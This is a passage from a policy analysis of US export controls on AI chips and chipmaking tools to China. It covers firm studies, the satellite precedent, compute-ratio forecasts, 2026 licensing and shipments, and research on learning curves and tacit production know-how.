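These companies lost more business than the rules required. They also became 50% to 75% more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared the goods would end up with a listed firm. Three years later they had not made up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, and bought more from companies in third countries. Such data cannot show how good the new suppliers' products were, and they mostly cover the years before the broad controls of October 2022.

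Four other studies examine the Chinese side. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods with possible military uses. US officials had planned to control 77 types of product but dropped 18, so the paper compares Chinese importers of the controlled goods with importers of the dropped ones. The other three study the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, counts patents. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) examines research budgets, and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines company accounts.

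| Study | Chinese companies affected | Change relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007, followed to 2013 | Research spending +49%; patent applications +41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms listed from 2013 to 2019 | Patent applications −10%, or −14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Listed firms, 2015 to 2022 | No significant change in research spending; total assets down |
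| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed firms, 2012 to 2024 | Revenue −58%; employment −33%; no significant change in solvency |

The results on research seem to conflict partly because some studies measure spending and others measure intensity, which is research spending divided by a measure of the company's size. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised Chinese manufacturers' research intensity by 16.58% in the following year. But intensity also rises when a company shrinks. If a company keeps spending 5 million yuan on research while its assets fall from 100 million yuan to 86 million, its intensity rises by 16%. Hayakawa and Yang think this explains some of the increases that other economists have found. The 49% rise in the table is in actual spending, but it was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched the companies more closely.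 The increase in patents was more robust.

The effects also vary by company. The clearest gains went to Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, whose related patent applications more than quadrupled after the 2007 rule. They started from almost nothing, so the increase came to 0.07 applications per company per year. Cao and colleagues likewise found modestly more patenting in the fields that listed firms draw on for their technology, and less in the fields that build on theirs. This roughly fits Triolo's picture of restricted factories as incubators for toolmakers, though the restricted factories themselves do worse.

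Chinese firms seem to have patented less partly because they lost contact with Americans. The entire fall in patents that Cao and colleagues measured came from Chinese firms that had worked with US inventors, and firms with large patent portfolios suffered less. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with others, so American companies may also be bringing less of their technology to China.

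Listed companies rarely fail. Albertson and colleagues found that they shrank, used up cash and kept more staff than their sales justified, as a company might if it expected to recover. However, the sample included only companies with three years of accounts after listing, so it left out any that closed quickly. Government help also makes a difference. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms facing a presumption of denial received more subsidies, while those under case-by-case review built up inventories instead.

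All these studies compare listed companies with unlisted ones, so they would miss any effect shared by both. Both groups would have benefited, for example, if American controls led Beijing to subsidise the whole chip industry or frightened every Chinese chipmaker into trying local tools. The comparison would also miss sales that moved from a listed company to an unlisted affiliate. The studies are good evidence that controls hurt the companies they target and help some of those companies' suppliers, but they cannot show whether China's chip industry as a whole is larger or smaller than it would have been without the controls.

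### Chips and tools

A ban on selling finished chips to China removes competition for Huawei, but a ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how many chips SMIC can make for Huawei.

The chip controls have almost certainly helped Chinese chip designers find customers. ITIF points out that TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019, when any designer could use the best foundry. After Washington cut Huawei off, Huawei had to develop its processors with SMIC, which gained a large, demanding customer it would otherwise have had little chance of winning. Cambricon and the other Chinese designers have also found buyers who would probably have preferred Nvidia.

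But those companies can sell only what Chinese factories produce, and here the tool controls have probably slowed China a great deal. Miller argues that if ASML had delivered the EUV machine that SMIC was due to receive in 2019, SMIC would have bought many more, the Chinese government would have paid for a rapid expansion, and SMIC would by now make more advanced AI chips than anyone except TSMC. Western companies might have invested less for fear that SMIC would drive down prices, as has already happened with older kinds of chip.

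This is an informed guess, and it may be too generous to SMIC, since Intel and Samsung have had EUV machines for years and still trail TSMC. But the pattern across the Chinese industry supports the general point, because China has advanced fastest where it could buy or make the necessary tools. CXMT has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC. YMTC has faced severe ones, but makers of NAND flash add capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which depends on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. China has advanced most slowly in processor chips with the finest features, which need lithography machines it can neither buy nor build. Prices and subsidies also differ between these markets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to tools.

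Tool controls also encourage substitution, and the patent studies suggest that Chinese suppliers respond to them. But replacing a lithography machine takes much longer than replacing an Nvidia processor with a Huawei one for everyday work. In the meantime, chip and tool controls together have left Huawei with more demand for its chips in late 2026 than it can meet.

Loosening chip controls would also have different effects from loosening tool controls. Selling more AI chips to China would take customers from Huawei only if Beijing allowed the purchases and Huawei had chips left over to sell. Selling China more chipmaking tools would directly raise its chip output. Anyone worried mainly about building up China's chip industry should therefore be less concerned about loosening controls on chips than on tools, which is ITIF's position.

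### Lost sales and American research

Controls might also help China catch up by weakening its American competitors. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to develop its argument about lost revenue. The model simulates a full break with the Chinese market, which goes much further than the restrictions Washington has imposed. It also assumes that research spending rises and falls with revenue, which is the point in dispute.

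So far there is little sign of such a decline. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty companies that found no harm to innovation. Crosignani and colleagues did not test research spending, but they found that investment held steady while jobs fell, which suggests that companies protected their long-term plans and cut elsewhere.

Toolmakers had the most to fear from the controls, and some warned of a "death spiral," but their business did very well in the first two years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Chinese factories rushed to buy whatever the rules still allowed, and in early 2024 China provided more than 40% of the revenue of both Applied Materials and Lam Research. Those sales sustained American research budgets, but they also equipped the Chinese factories that now have to buy half of their new tools from Chinese suppliers.

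That makes the early evidence less reassuring than it looks, because stockpiling ends and Nvidia's record sales to American customers would hide almost any loss in China. The damage would show only once Chinese customers had finished switching suppliers or the AI boom had faded. A less obvious harm has already appeared. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that American and allied companies with a smaller presence in China find it harder to follow what the Chinese industry is doing. Officials who want to set export limits by China's capabilities, as Moolenaar and others propose, rely partly on such knowledge.

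### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often cite what happened to American satellite makers after 1999. Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed in 1995 and 1996, and a congressional committee concluded that the manufacturers Hughes and Loral had improperly helped Chinese engineers find out why. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons. From March 1999, American companies needed permission for almost any foreign sale, and often for technical discussions with customers in allied countries.

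European competitors took advantage of the US restrictions on satellite exports. The company now called Thales Alenia Space designed satellites without controlled American parts and sold them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the US arms regulations. China launched several of them on its own rockets. The American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies blamed the rules for $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control only in November 2014, after more than 15 years, and the ban on sending them to China remained.

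The decline also had other causes. Orders collapsed after the telecommunications bust of 2000, and European governments had supported their own manufacturers for decades. Operators bought only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change market shares a lot. Still, the rules probably did put customers off, since there would otherwise have been little reason to advertise a satellite as free of American parts.

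The comparison between satellites and AI chips is weakest on alternative suppliers. Satellite buyers could turn to experienced European manufacturers that US controls did not cover. Nvidia's processors have no European or Japanese equivalent, and the foreign direct product rules cover chips that TSMC makes. American toolmakers are more like the satellite companies, because they have strong competitors in Japan and the Netherlands. Crosignani and colleagues point out that ASML's sales to restricted Chinese firms rose for years while American companies held back. The Japanese and Dutch governments have since adopted similar controls, which reduces the problem for as long as they keep them.

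The satellite rules also burdened sales to every country, whereas the chip controls fall mainly on China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have required licences worldwide and so come much closer to the satellite rules. The new licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries move slightly in that direction. If buyers there began asking for AI servers without American chips, that would be the best sign that the chip controls were having the same effect as the satellite rules. In July 2025, AI Frontiers could find only one example outside China, a plan to install 3,000 Ascend processors in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government soon retracted.

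The satellite case shows that a leader can lose customers through its own export rules, but it is weaker evidence for the critics' other claim, that such rules help Chinese competitors. Most of those customers went to Europe, and China's satellite makers won only a handful of foreign orders, from countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela.

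## How much selling chips to China narrows the lead in computing power

Export controls take years to change a chip industry, but an imported processor adds to China's compute as soon as somebody installs it. Analysts measure the effect with the compute ratio:

US compute ÷ (Chinese production + legal imports + smuggled chips)

Analysts convert the chips into a common unit so they can add weak and strong ones together. They count rented compute separately because it never becomes part of China's own stock.

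The ratio of American to Chinese computing power is very sensitive to imports because China's other supply is so small. Suppose the ratio starts at 21 to 1 and American computing power stays the same. If China imports 4.25 times as much as its other supply, its total grows to 5.25 times its old size and the ratio falls to 4 to 1 (21 ÷ 5.25). Lowering the ratio from 4 to 2 would then take more additional imports than lowering it from 21 to 4 did.

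### The Institute for Progress forecasts

The most detailed public forecasts began with IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which measures both countries' computing power in units of the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. IFP used Nvidia's expected growth and share of TSMC's packaging capacity to calculate that American companies would supply chips equal to 6.89 million B300s in 2026. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of them, or 5.17 million. For China, it averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000 B300s, and added 50% for other Chinese designers. That came to 167,000, a US lead of 31 to 1.

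Two months later, IFP replaced the single figure with a range of 21 to 49 in its study of the H200. The difference comes from number formats. Shorter numbers speed up a chip's arithmetic but cause more rounding errors. The B300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit ones. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers and cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, and neither could the Huawei chips in IFP's forecast.

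TPP, the regulators' measure, is based on the B300's 4-bit speed, whether or not anyone uses it. Measured at 8 bits, Chinese production equals about 250,000 B300s instead of 167,000, and the ratio is 21. If American developers use 4-bit arithmetic on a large scale, IFP counts 70% of their new compute as three times as fast, which raises the American total 2.4-fold and the ratio to 49. But in December 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer that had trained a model in a way that used the extra speed. The 8-bit figures are therefore safer for comparing training capacity, and all later conversions use them.

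IFP then varied how much China would buy. In the mildest case, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the middle case it buys 45%, about the share of revenue that some American toolmakers earned in China during the stockpiling of 2024. The most extreme case includes sales by every American chip designer. IFP also considered whether manufacturers could expand to meet the Chinese orders or would have to divert chips from other customers. The October results were for the B30A, a proposed half-strength B300 that President Trump decided not to allow.

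| IFP's Blackwell scenario for 2026 | Ratio if output expands | Ratio if Chinese orders displace others |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, but smugglers take 4% of American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys on a similar scale from all American designers | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) |

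IFP's December study forecasts that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 21 to between 4.0 and 1.3, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. The body of the study labels both this range and a higher one, 6.7 to 2.1, as 4-bit, but the lower range must be the 8-bit one because 4-bit arithmetic can only raise the American total. The study's summary gives a different range, 6.7 to 1.2.

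Selling China H200s, which are from the previous generation, could have almost the same effect on the lead as selling it Blackwell chips. Nvidia has advertised Blackwell as 30 times as good as the H200 at running models, but IFP attributes most of that to a comparison that favors Blackwell. The comparison uses 4-bit numbers only for Blackwell, involves a task that needs 72 closely linked chips, and ignores price. After correcting for all three, IFP finds that Blackwell's advantage for the same money is about 1.7 times, though it can reach five times on some large models. For training, a Chinese lab would pay about 50% more to build a cluster of H200s as powerful as an American one, and the Chinese government could cover part of the bill. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips from Hopper, the H200's generation.

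Smuggling accounts for part of the fall from 21 to 4, because the H200 scenarios include it and the starting figure does not. If smugglers took 4% of American output, they would bring in the equivalent of 276,000 B300s, more than China's entire production, and the ratio would be about 10 even without legal sales. Legal sales would then account for the drop from 10 to 4, which is still large but much smaller than the drop from 21.

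### Other estimates of the ratio

Chris McGuire, writing for CFR after Trump approved H200 sales to China, judged that selling three million of the chips in 2026 would at least triple the computing power China could add that year. Three million H200s have the 8-bit speed of about 1.2 million B300s, so they would triple a supply equivalent to 600,000 B300s. That supply is only slightly more than IFP's figures for Chinese production and smuggling combined, so the two forecasts broadly agree.

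The American lead is smaller when measured by all the chips each country owns than by new chips alone, because China's stock includes many American chips it bought before the controls. Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate of 9 to 12 is a ratio of total stocks. In October 2025, IFP cited a roughly fivefold American lead in AI supercomputers. A year of imports changes the ratio of total stocks less than the ratio of that year's new chips, but the imported chips remain part of China's stock until they wear out.

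IFP also seems to have underestimated Chinese supply. It expected all Chinese designers to provide the equivalent of 250,000 B300s in 2026, but the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei processors shipped in China in the first six months. If those were all Ascend 910Cs, Huawei alone delivered the equivalent of about 170,000 B300s in half a year. Some of them may contain silicon that Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC, which IFP thinks was enough for the equivalent of 290,000 B300s by TPP, so shipments could far exceed what Chinese factories made. American output may also have exceeded the forecast. But if China's own supply is closer to 500,000 B300s than to 250,000, the ratio without imports is about 10, and any given shipment narrows it by a smaller proportion.

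### Smuggled and rented chips

IFP's figure for smuggling is the weakest number in its forecasts. It starts from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If those were all H100s, they made up 4% of that year's American compute. IFP applied the same 4% to 2026, when it expected American output to be more than seven times as large. For that to be right, smugglers would have to move the equivalent of about a million H100s in one year. Feith's middle estimate to the Senate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025 was 660,000. A black market could grow that fast, but there is no particular reason to expect it to grow as fast as TSMC's production.

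Prices suggest that smuggling hasn't met Chinese companies' demand for chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers could meet demand, competition among them should have kept prices from rising so much.

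Legal and smuggled supply may also be harder to separate than the formula implies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on intermediaries that could be smuggling fronts. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out compute in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and is also suspected of diverting chips to China. Its chips would count as rented if they stayed in Southeast Asia and as smuggled if they were diverted.

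Most public estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent overseas don't include a number. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) calls the reported scale "marginal" and too small to show that China depends on American chips, but gives no figure. That judgment is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's expectation that losing its overseas compute would double the time it needs for a major model. A rough calculation shows how much rentals could affect the US lead. IFP forecasts that buyers outside the United States and China will receive the equivalent of 1.72 million B300s in 2026. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of that, they would have the use of another 172,000, about two-thirds as many as IFP expected Chinese factories to make. Counting those chips as Chinese would reduce the US-to-China ratio from 21 to 12.

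### Chips requested, licensed and delivered

We can compare the forecasts with what happened using the licensing records that the House committee released, which cover December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, a number similar to McGuire's three million. The Commerce Department licensed 879,868, about a quarter of that number.

Only some of the approved chips were H200s. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 272,000 chips from Nvidia and 300,000 from AMD, and does not name the maker of the remaining 308,000 or so. The Nvidia chips include 75,000 each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The AMD chips are for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video app Kuaishou. Nvidia's H200 has 40% of a B300's 8-bit speed, and AMD's MI325X has about 52%. Together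 the licensed chips match the 8-bit speed of between 390,000 and 430,000 B300s, depending on who made the unattributed ones.

The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" and dated 11 May 2026. Brookings reports that Chinese companies had not bought any H200s by mid-May. Exports were still minimal in July. Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 H200s each, a source told Reuters (via AsiaOne).

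Nvidia's sales figures suggest a similar total. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Before the shortage, an H200 cost very roughly $35,000 as part of a server, so that would be about 70,000 chips. Interim chief executive Colette Kress announced a halt in shipments on the November earnings call without giving a reason, and Nvidia has left these products out of its forecast.

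The next table uses these quantities to calculate the compute ratio. It holds American compute at 5.17 million B300s and Chinese production at 250,000, as in IFP's forecast. The last column adds IFP's high figure for smuggling.

| H200-class chips added to China's supply | Number | Equivalent in B300s | Ratio without smuggling | Ratio with smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 21 | 10 |
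| Nvidia's sales, August to October 2026 | About 70,000 | 28,000 | 19 | 9 |
| H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 240,000 | 11 | 7 |
| Licensed by May 2026 | 879,868 | About 400,000 | 8 | 6 |
| Requested by May 2026 | 3.4 million | About 1.5 million | 3 | 2.5 |

Actual sales have hardly changed the ratio, but the licences would have reduced it a great deal if Chinese companies had been able to use them in full. With 4-bit arithmetic, the licensed chips would reduce the ratio by about the same proportion, from 49 to 19 instead of from 21 to 8, because neither the H200 nor the Chinese chips in the forecast gain anything from the shorter numbers.

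The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which two unnamed people described to Reuters, are the most surprising and least certain entry. At normal prices, that many H200s would cost around $20 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts for the quarter, so most of the stock either still belonged to Nvidia or reached Hong Kong in some other way. The stock is also slightly larger than the total number of Nvidia chips Washington could have licensed by May, although officials approved more buyers in July. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong lacks the power to run the licensed chips that have to stay there.

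If the report is right, chips with nearly as much computing power as IFP expected China to produce in a year were sitting unused in storage. Making them had already taken memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into Blackwell chips for American buyers. IFP had warned about this trade-off, and the January 2026 rule was meant to prevent it.

### Why Beijing held back

Chinese officials have been limiting purchases of American chips since the summer of 2025. That July, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let outsiders spy on the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. Regulators then told companies not to buy the H20, and according to Brookings, Nvidia sold none of the H20s that Washington had just agreed to license.

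Beijing's policy on the H200 has been less absolute. ETO reports that early in 2026 it authorised Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy 400,000 of the chips, but the companies did not immediately place orders. Beijing was considering a rule that would tie every H200 purchase to a quota of domestic chips, and the US State Department was holding up licences by pressing for a security review. By July, China was reportedly allowing fewer than 200,000 chips. According to James, US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

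Chinese commentators who favour buying American chips largely agree with American supporters of strict controls that China lacks computing power rather than engineers or ideas. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has published an interview acknowledging that the American chips then available to China could not meet the needs of the largest models.

Opponents worry most that Washington will change its mind, as it did with the H20 after Chinese companies had built data centres around the chip. *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, argued that a temporary relaxation could not restore trust. Other writers fear that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just as they begin to win large orders, or that foreign chips contain hidden controls. Some also worry that relying on CUDA will make it harder to move to CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

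Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. For years Chinese officials kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market while the local network, UnionPay, improved, even though merchants got worse service. Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment until 2024. The comparison explains Beijing's patience well, but it makes success look easier than it is, because UnionPay did not need a machine that only one Dutch company can build, and card payments were not improving several-fold every few years while it caught up.

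### Do the imports add to Chinese chips or replace them?

IFP's argument that US chip sales add to China's computing power depends on Chinese chipmakers selling everything they can produce. Evidence from 2026 supports that premise. Huawei had more orders than it could fill, the price of smuggled servers tripled, and American suppliers sought permission to sell China millions of chips. In these conditions, extra H200s mostly go to buyers who would otherwise have waited or paid a smuggler.

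The size of the shortage is harder to judge, because buyers may be ordering more than they need. Three Chinese companies ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a weaker workstation card that they can buy under the export rules, and orders from all of China exceeded six million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the figure at 1%. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have good reason to ask for ten times what they need. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications may be inflated for the same reason.

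Because Beijing rations imports of US chips, the ones it admits are more likely to add to China's computing power instead of replacing domestic chips. Officials let in H200s mainly for training, where Chinese processors are weakest, and reserve much of the other work for domestic chips. China therefore gains computing power while Huawei loses few sales, which makes these the worst terms on which to sell if Washington hoped to take customers away from Huawei.

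Imports could still replace American chips that China already smuggles or rents. If a legal H200 replaces a smuggled one, the compute ratio stays the same, and Washington at least knows who has the chip. Imports could also reduce the effort that Chinese engineers put into domestic hardware. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's chips at the Chinese government's urging but could not complete the run. Each such attempt exposes faults for Huawei to fix, and engineers with enough H200s would have less reason to try again.

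Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, expects large H200 purchases to "weaken incentives" for Chinese companies to adapt their software to local chips. Chinese officials evidently agree, since they are turning away processors that Chinese companies want. IFP replies that Chinese labs will help Huawei with its software whatever Washington does, and that better software is of little use if Huawei can't make enough chips. IFP's argument is convincing for the next year or two, but it becomes less so as Chinese factories expand, because software would then be the main thing holding Huawei back.

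None of this has been properly tested, because about 70,000 H200s is few compared with the roughly two million AI chips that suppliers shipped in China in six months. Sales of a million a year might affect Huawei's orders in ways that sales of 70,000 could not, but Beijing would probably stop the sales if they did.

### An unwilling buyer

The orders for the RTX PRO 5500 are good evidence that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia. They offered about $11,400 per card, although Nvidia did not design the cards for large data centres. The large internet companies also have a reason to avoid relying on Huawei, which competes with them in cloud computing and AI models. According to IDC, Nvidia supplied about a third of the chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so Brookings overstated the case when it wrote in June that American companies had "exactly zero" of the Chinese market.

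But even when companies want to buy the chips, the Chinese government can prevent the dependence Lutnick and Huang had in mind by limiting imports. It has strong reason to do so, since Chinese opponents of the H200 fear that dependence.

The United States can still sell computing power to China, but Beijing largely sets the terms. Chinese officials can accept the chips that help most with training, reject the rest, and change the quantity when domestic supply improves or talks go badly. In December 2025, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that China might reject the H200 and then ask for Blackwell chips.

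Even after Nvidia's halt in November, it is unclear how much Beijing's resistance contributed to the weak sales. Large numbers of chips were already stuck in Hong Kong by then, which suggests that Chinese import approval was the main obstacle, but political pressure on Nvidia in Washington was also growing. Imports could also continue despite the halt. If 600,000 H200s are still in Hong Kong, Chinese officials could cut the compute ratio for 2026 from about 19 to 10 by letting them across the border.

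## Why production know-how is hard to copy and easy to lose

Importing H200 chips gives China computing power but not the know-how to make them. Know-how is the production skill that people and teams build through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Looser controls could do lasting damage to the American lead in chipmaking if they helped Chinese companies acquire this skill, or if American and allied companies lost it. Economists and historians have studied how producers gain and lose know-how, mostly in older memory chips, aircraft and weapons.

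### The learning curve

In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage every time the maker's total output to date doubles. Economists call this the learning curve:

unit cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. A company that has made eight times as many units as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 times the rival's, or about half.

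A leader's head start fades unless it keeps producing faster than its followers. Suppose a leader has made four units when a follower makes its first, and the leader's cost per unit is 36% lower. If both then produce at the same speed, the leader will have made 103 units when the follower has made 100, and their costs per unit will differ by only about 1%.

In chipmaking, learning mostly means raising the yield, the share of chips that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life and less than 10% later on. If the cost of a wafer stays the same, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by eight-ninths. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a reduction that large takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. SMIC's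 reported yield on Huawei's processors was in the middle of that range in early 2025, so the company needs volume as well as good engineers to improve it.

### Learning from rivals

Irwin and Klenow wanted to know how much companies learn from their own production and how much from other people's. They had quarterly sales figures for 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992, but no figures on costs, so they inferred each company's cost from its market share. In their model, all companies sell at one market price, and those with lower costs sell more. A company with 18% of the market has costs 10% below the price, while one with 9% has costs 5% below it. (These costs are net of the future savings a company expects from the practice.)

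Each doubling of production experience cut costs by an average of 20%, with estimates for individual chips ranging from 14% to 29%. A company learned only about 0.3 times as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own. Whether the rival was in the same country or abroad made no clear difference, and Japanese companies learned no faster than others.

A leader's advantage is smaller when companies learn from each other. If one company has made 8 units and its rival has made 1, and each unit a rival makes adds 0.3 times as much experience as a unit of a company's own, the leader's experience is 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 8.3 and the follower's is 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4. The ratio is 2.4 instead of 8, so the leader's cost is about 25% below the follower's instead of 50%. If both also learned from other producers, the difference would be smaller still.

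How the knowledge travelled is unclear. Engineers may have carried it from job to job, or companies may have traded it, but joint-venture partners did not appear to learn more from each other than from other companies. Companies could also license technology and buy machines across borders much more freely then than SMIC can now. The 0.3 figure may therefore be too high for what SMIC learns from TSMC.

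The 20% figure is also less certain than it looks. Costs fall with time as well as with output. When Irwin and Klenow accounted for time separately, the estimated learning rate for one generation dropped from 18% to 1%, though the average across generations hardly changed. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, found less learning once it accounted for companies making several products, and more learning early in a chip's life than later.

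### A new contest with each generation

Irwin and Klenow found that experience making one generation of DRAM noticeably lowered the cost of making the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered the market and five left, even though the newcomers had never made the older chip.

Each generation therefore partly reopens the competition. The leader may start first and expand fastest again, but it cannot rely on its earlier cost advantage. Because DRAM generations lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow thought any benefit from government support for the industry might be short-lived. A cost advantage that a country gained through export controls could disappear just as quickly.

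By contrast, *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning between generations was "pervasive" in EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. A beginner could also still start behind Samsung in DRAM, because the DRAM calculation measured only the effect of having made many chips of the previous generation. It set aside permanent differences between companies, including what they had gained from earlier research.

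Newcomers in the 1980s could also buy the machines they needed. SMIC cannot buy an EUV machine, so it cannot adopt a new process node that requires one, even if little of its rivals' experience carries over to that node. Controls on tools can therefore preserve a lead that experience alone would not. Loosening them just as the industry changed generations would be especially risky, because Chinese companies would be entering when the leaders' experience counted least.

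### How companies forget

An ordinary learning curve assumes that a company never loses what it has learned. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* tested this with records from Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. At first labour per plane fell as expected, and the 112th took about a sixth as many hours as the first. Then orders dropped in a recession, and later planes began to take more labour, even after production recovered.

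The standard learning curve leaves almost half of the variation in labour unexplained. Benkard reduced that to 7% with a model in which Lockheed lost 4% of its experience every month, leaving 61% after a year, and only about 70% of the remaining experience applied to a redesigned version of the plane. Neither a strike in 1977 nor changes in wages and material prices explained the pattern as well.

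Staff turnover probably caused much of Lockheed's loss of know-how. The company laid off workers when orders fell and often couldn't rehire the same people. Its union contract also let employees claim vacancies by seniority, so filling one job could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

A company on the 20% learning curve that stopped production and lost 40% of its experience a year would have 36% of that experience left after two years (0.6 × 0.6), and its unit cost would be about 39% higher (0.36^(−0.32) = 1.39). Benkard's figures imply a larger setback for Lockheed, about 85% more labour per plane after two idle years, because they combine forgetting with a steeper learning curve.

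Forgetting also makes it easier for others to catch up, because a long history counts for less. In the L-1011 model, the experience of a company with steady output levels off at about 25 months of production, however long it has been in business. A newcomer that matched its output for two years would need only about a third more labour per plane than the older company. Without forgetting, a newcomer with two years of production would have about twice the cost of a company with 20 years on the ordinary 20% curve.

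These numbers probably don't apply directly to chips. Benkard doubts that forgetting is important in every industry. Researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, where people learn by repeating tasks and staff turnover is high. Chip engineers learn largely by adjusting a process, and the new machine settings remain when an engineer leaves. A chip factory that keeps running is therefore unlikely to lose 40% of its experience in a year. A factory that closes could lose much more than its settings, because the people who understood why those settings worked would find other jobs.

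If recent production matters most, export controls affect the lead partly by determining which companies get to practise. Selling H200s to China would not reduce SMIC's practice as long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Tool controls give AMEC practice that Lam Research would otherwise get, but SMIC also learns more slowly if it has fewer good machines to run.

### Skills that people cannot write down

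Practice matters partly because engineers cannot put everything they learn into a manual. Researchers distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". Tacit knowledge is what people have not expressed that way and perhaps cannot.

The nuclear powers are a good test of the difference, because governments have spent enormous sums recording weapons designs and stealing them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge was crucial, based on the history of these programmes and interviews with designers. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives these dates.

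| Country | Start | First test | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 people who had worked on the American bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy an earlier design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but no experienced designers |

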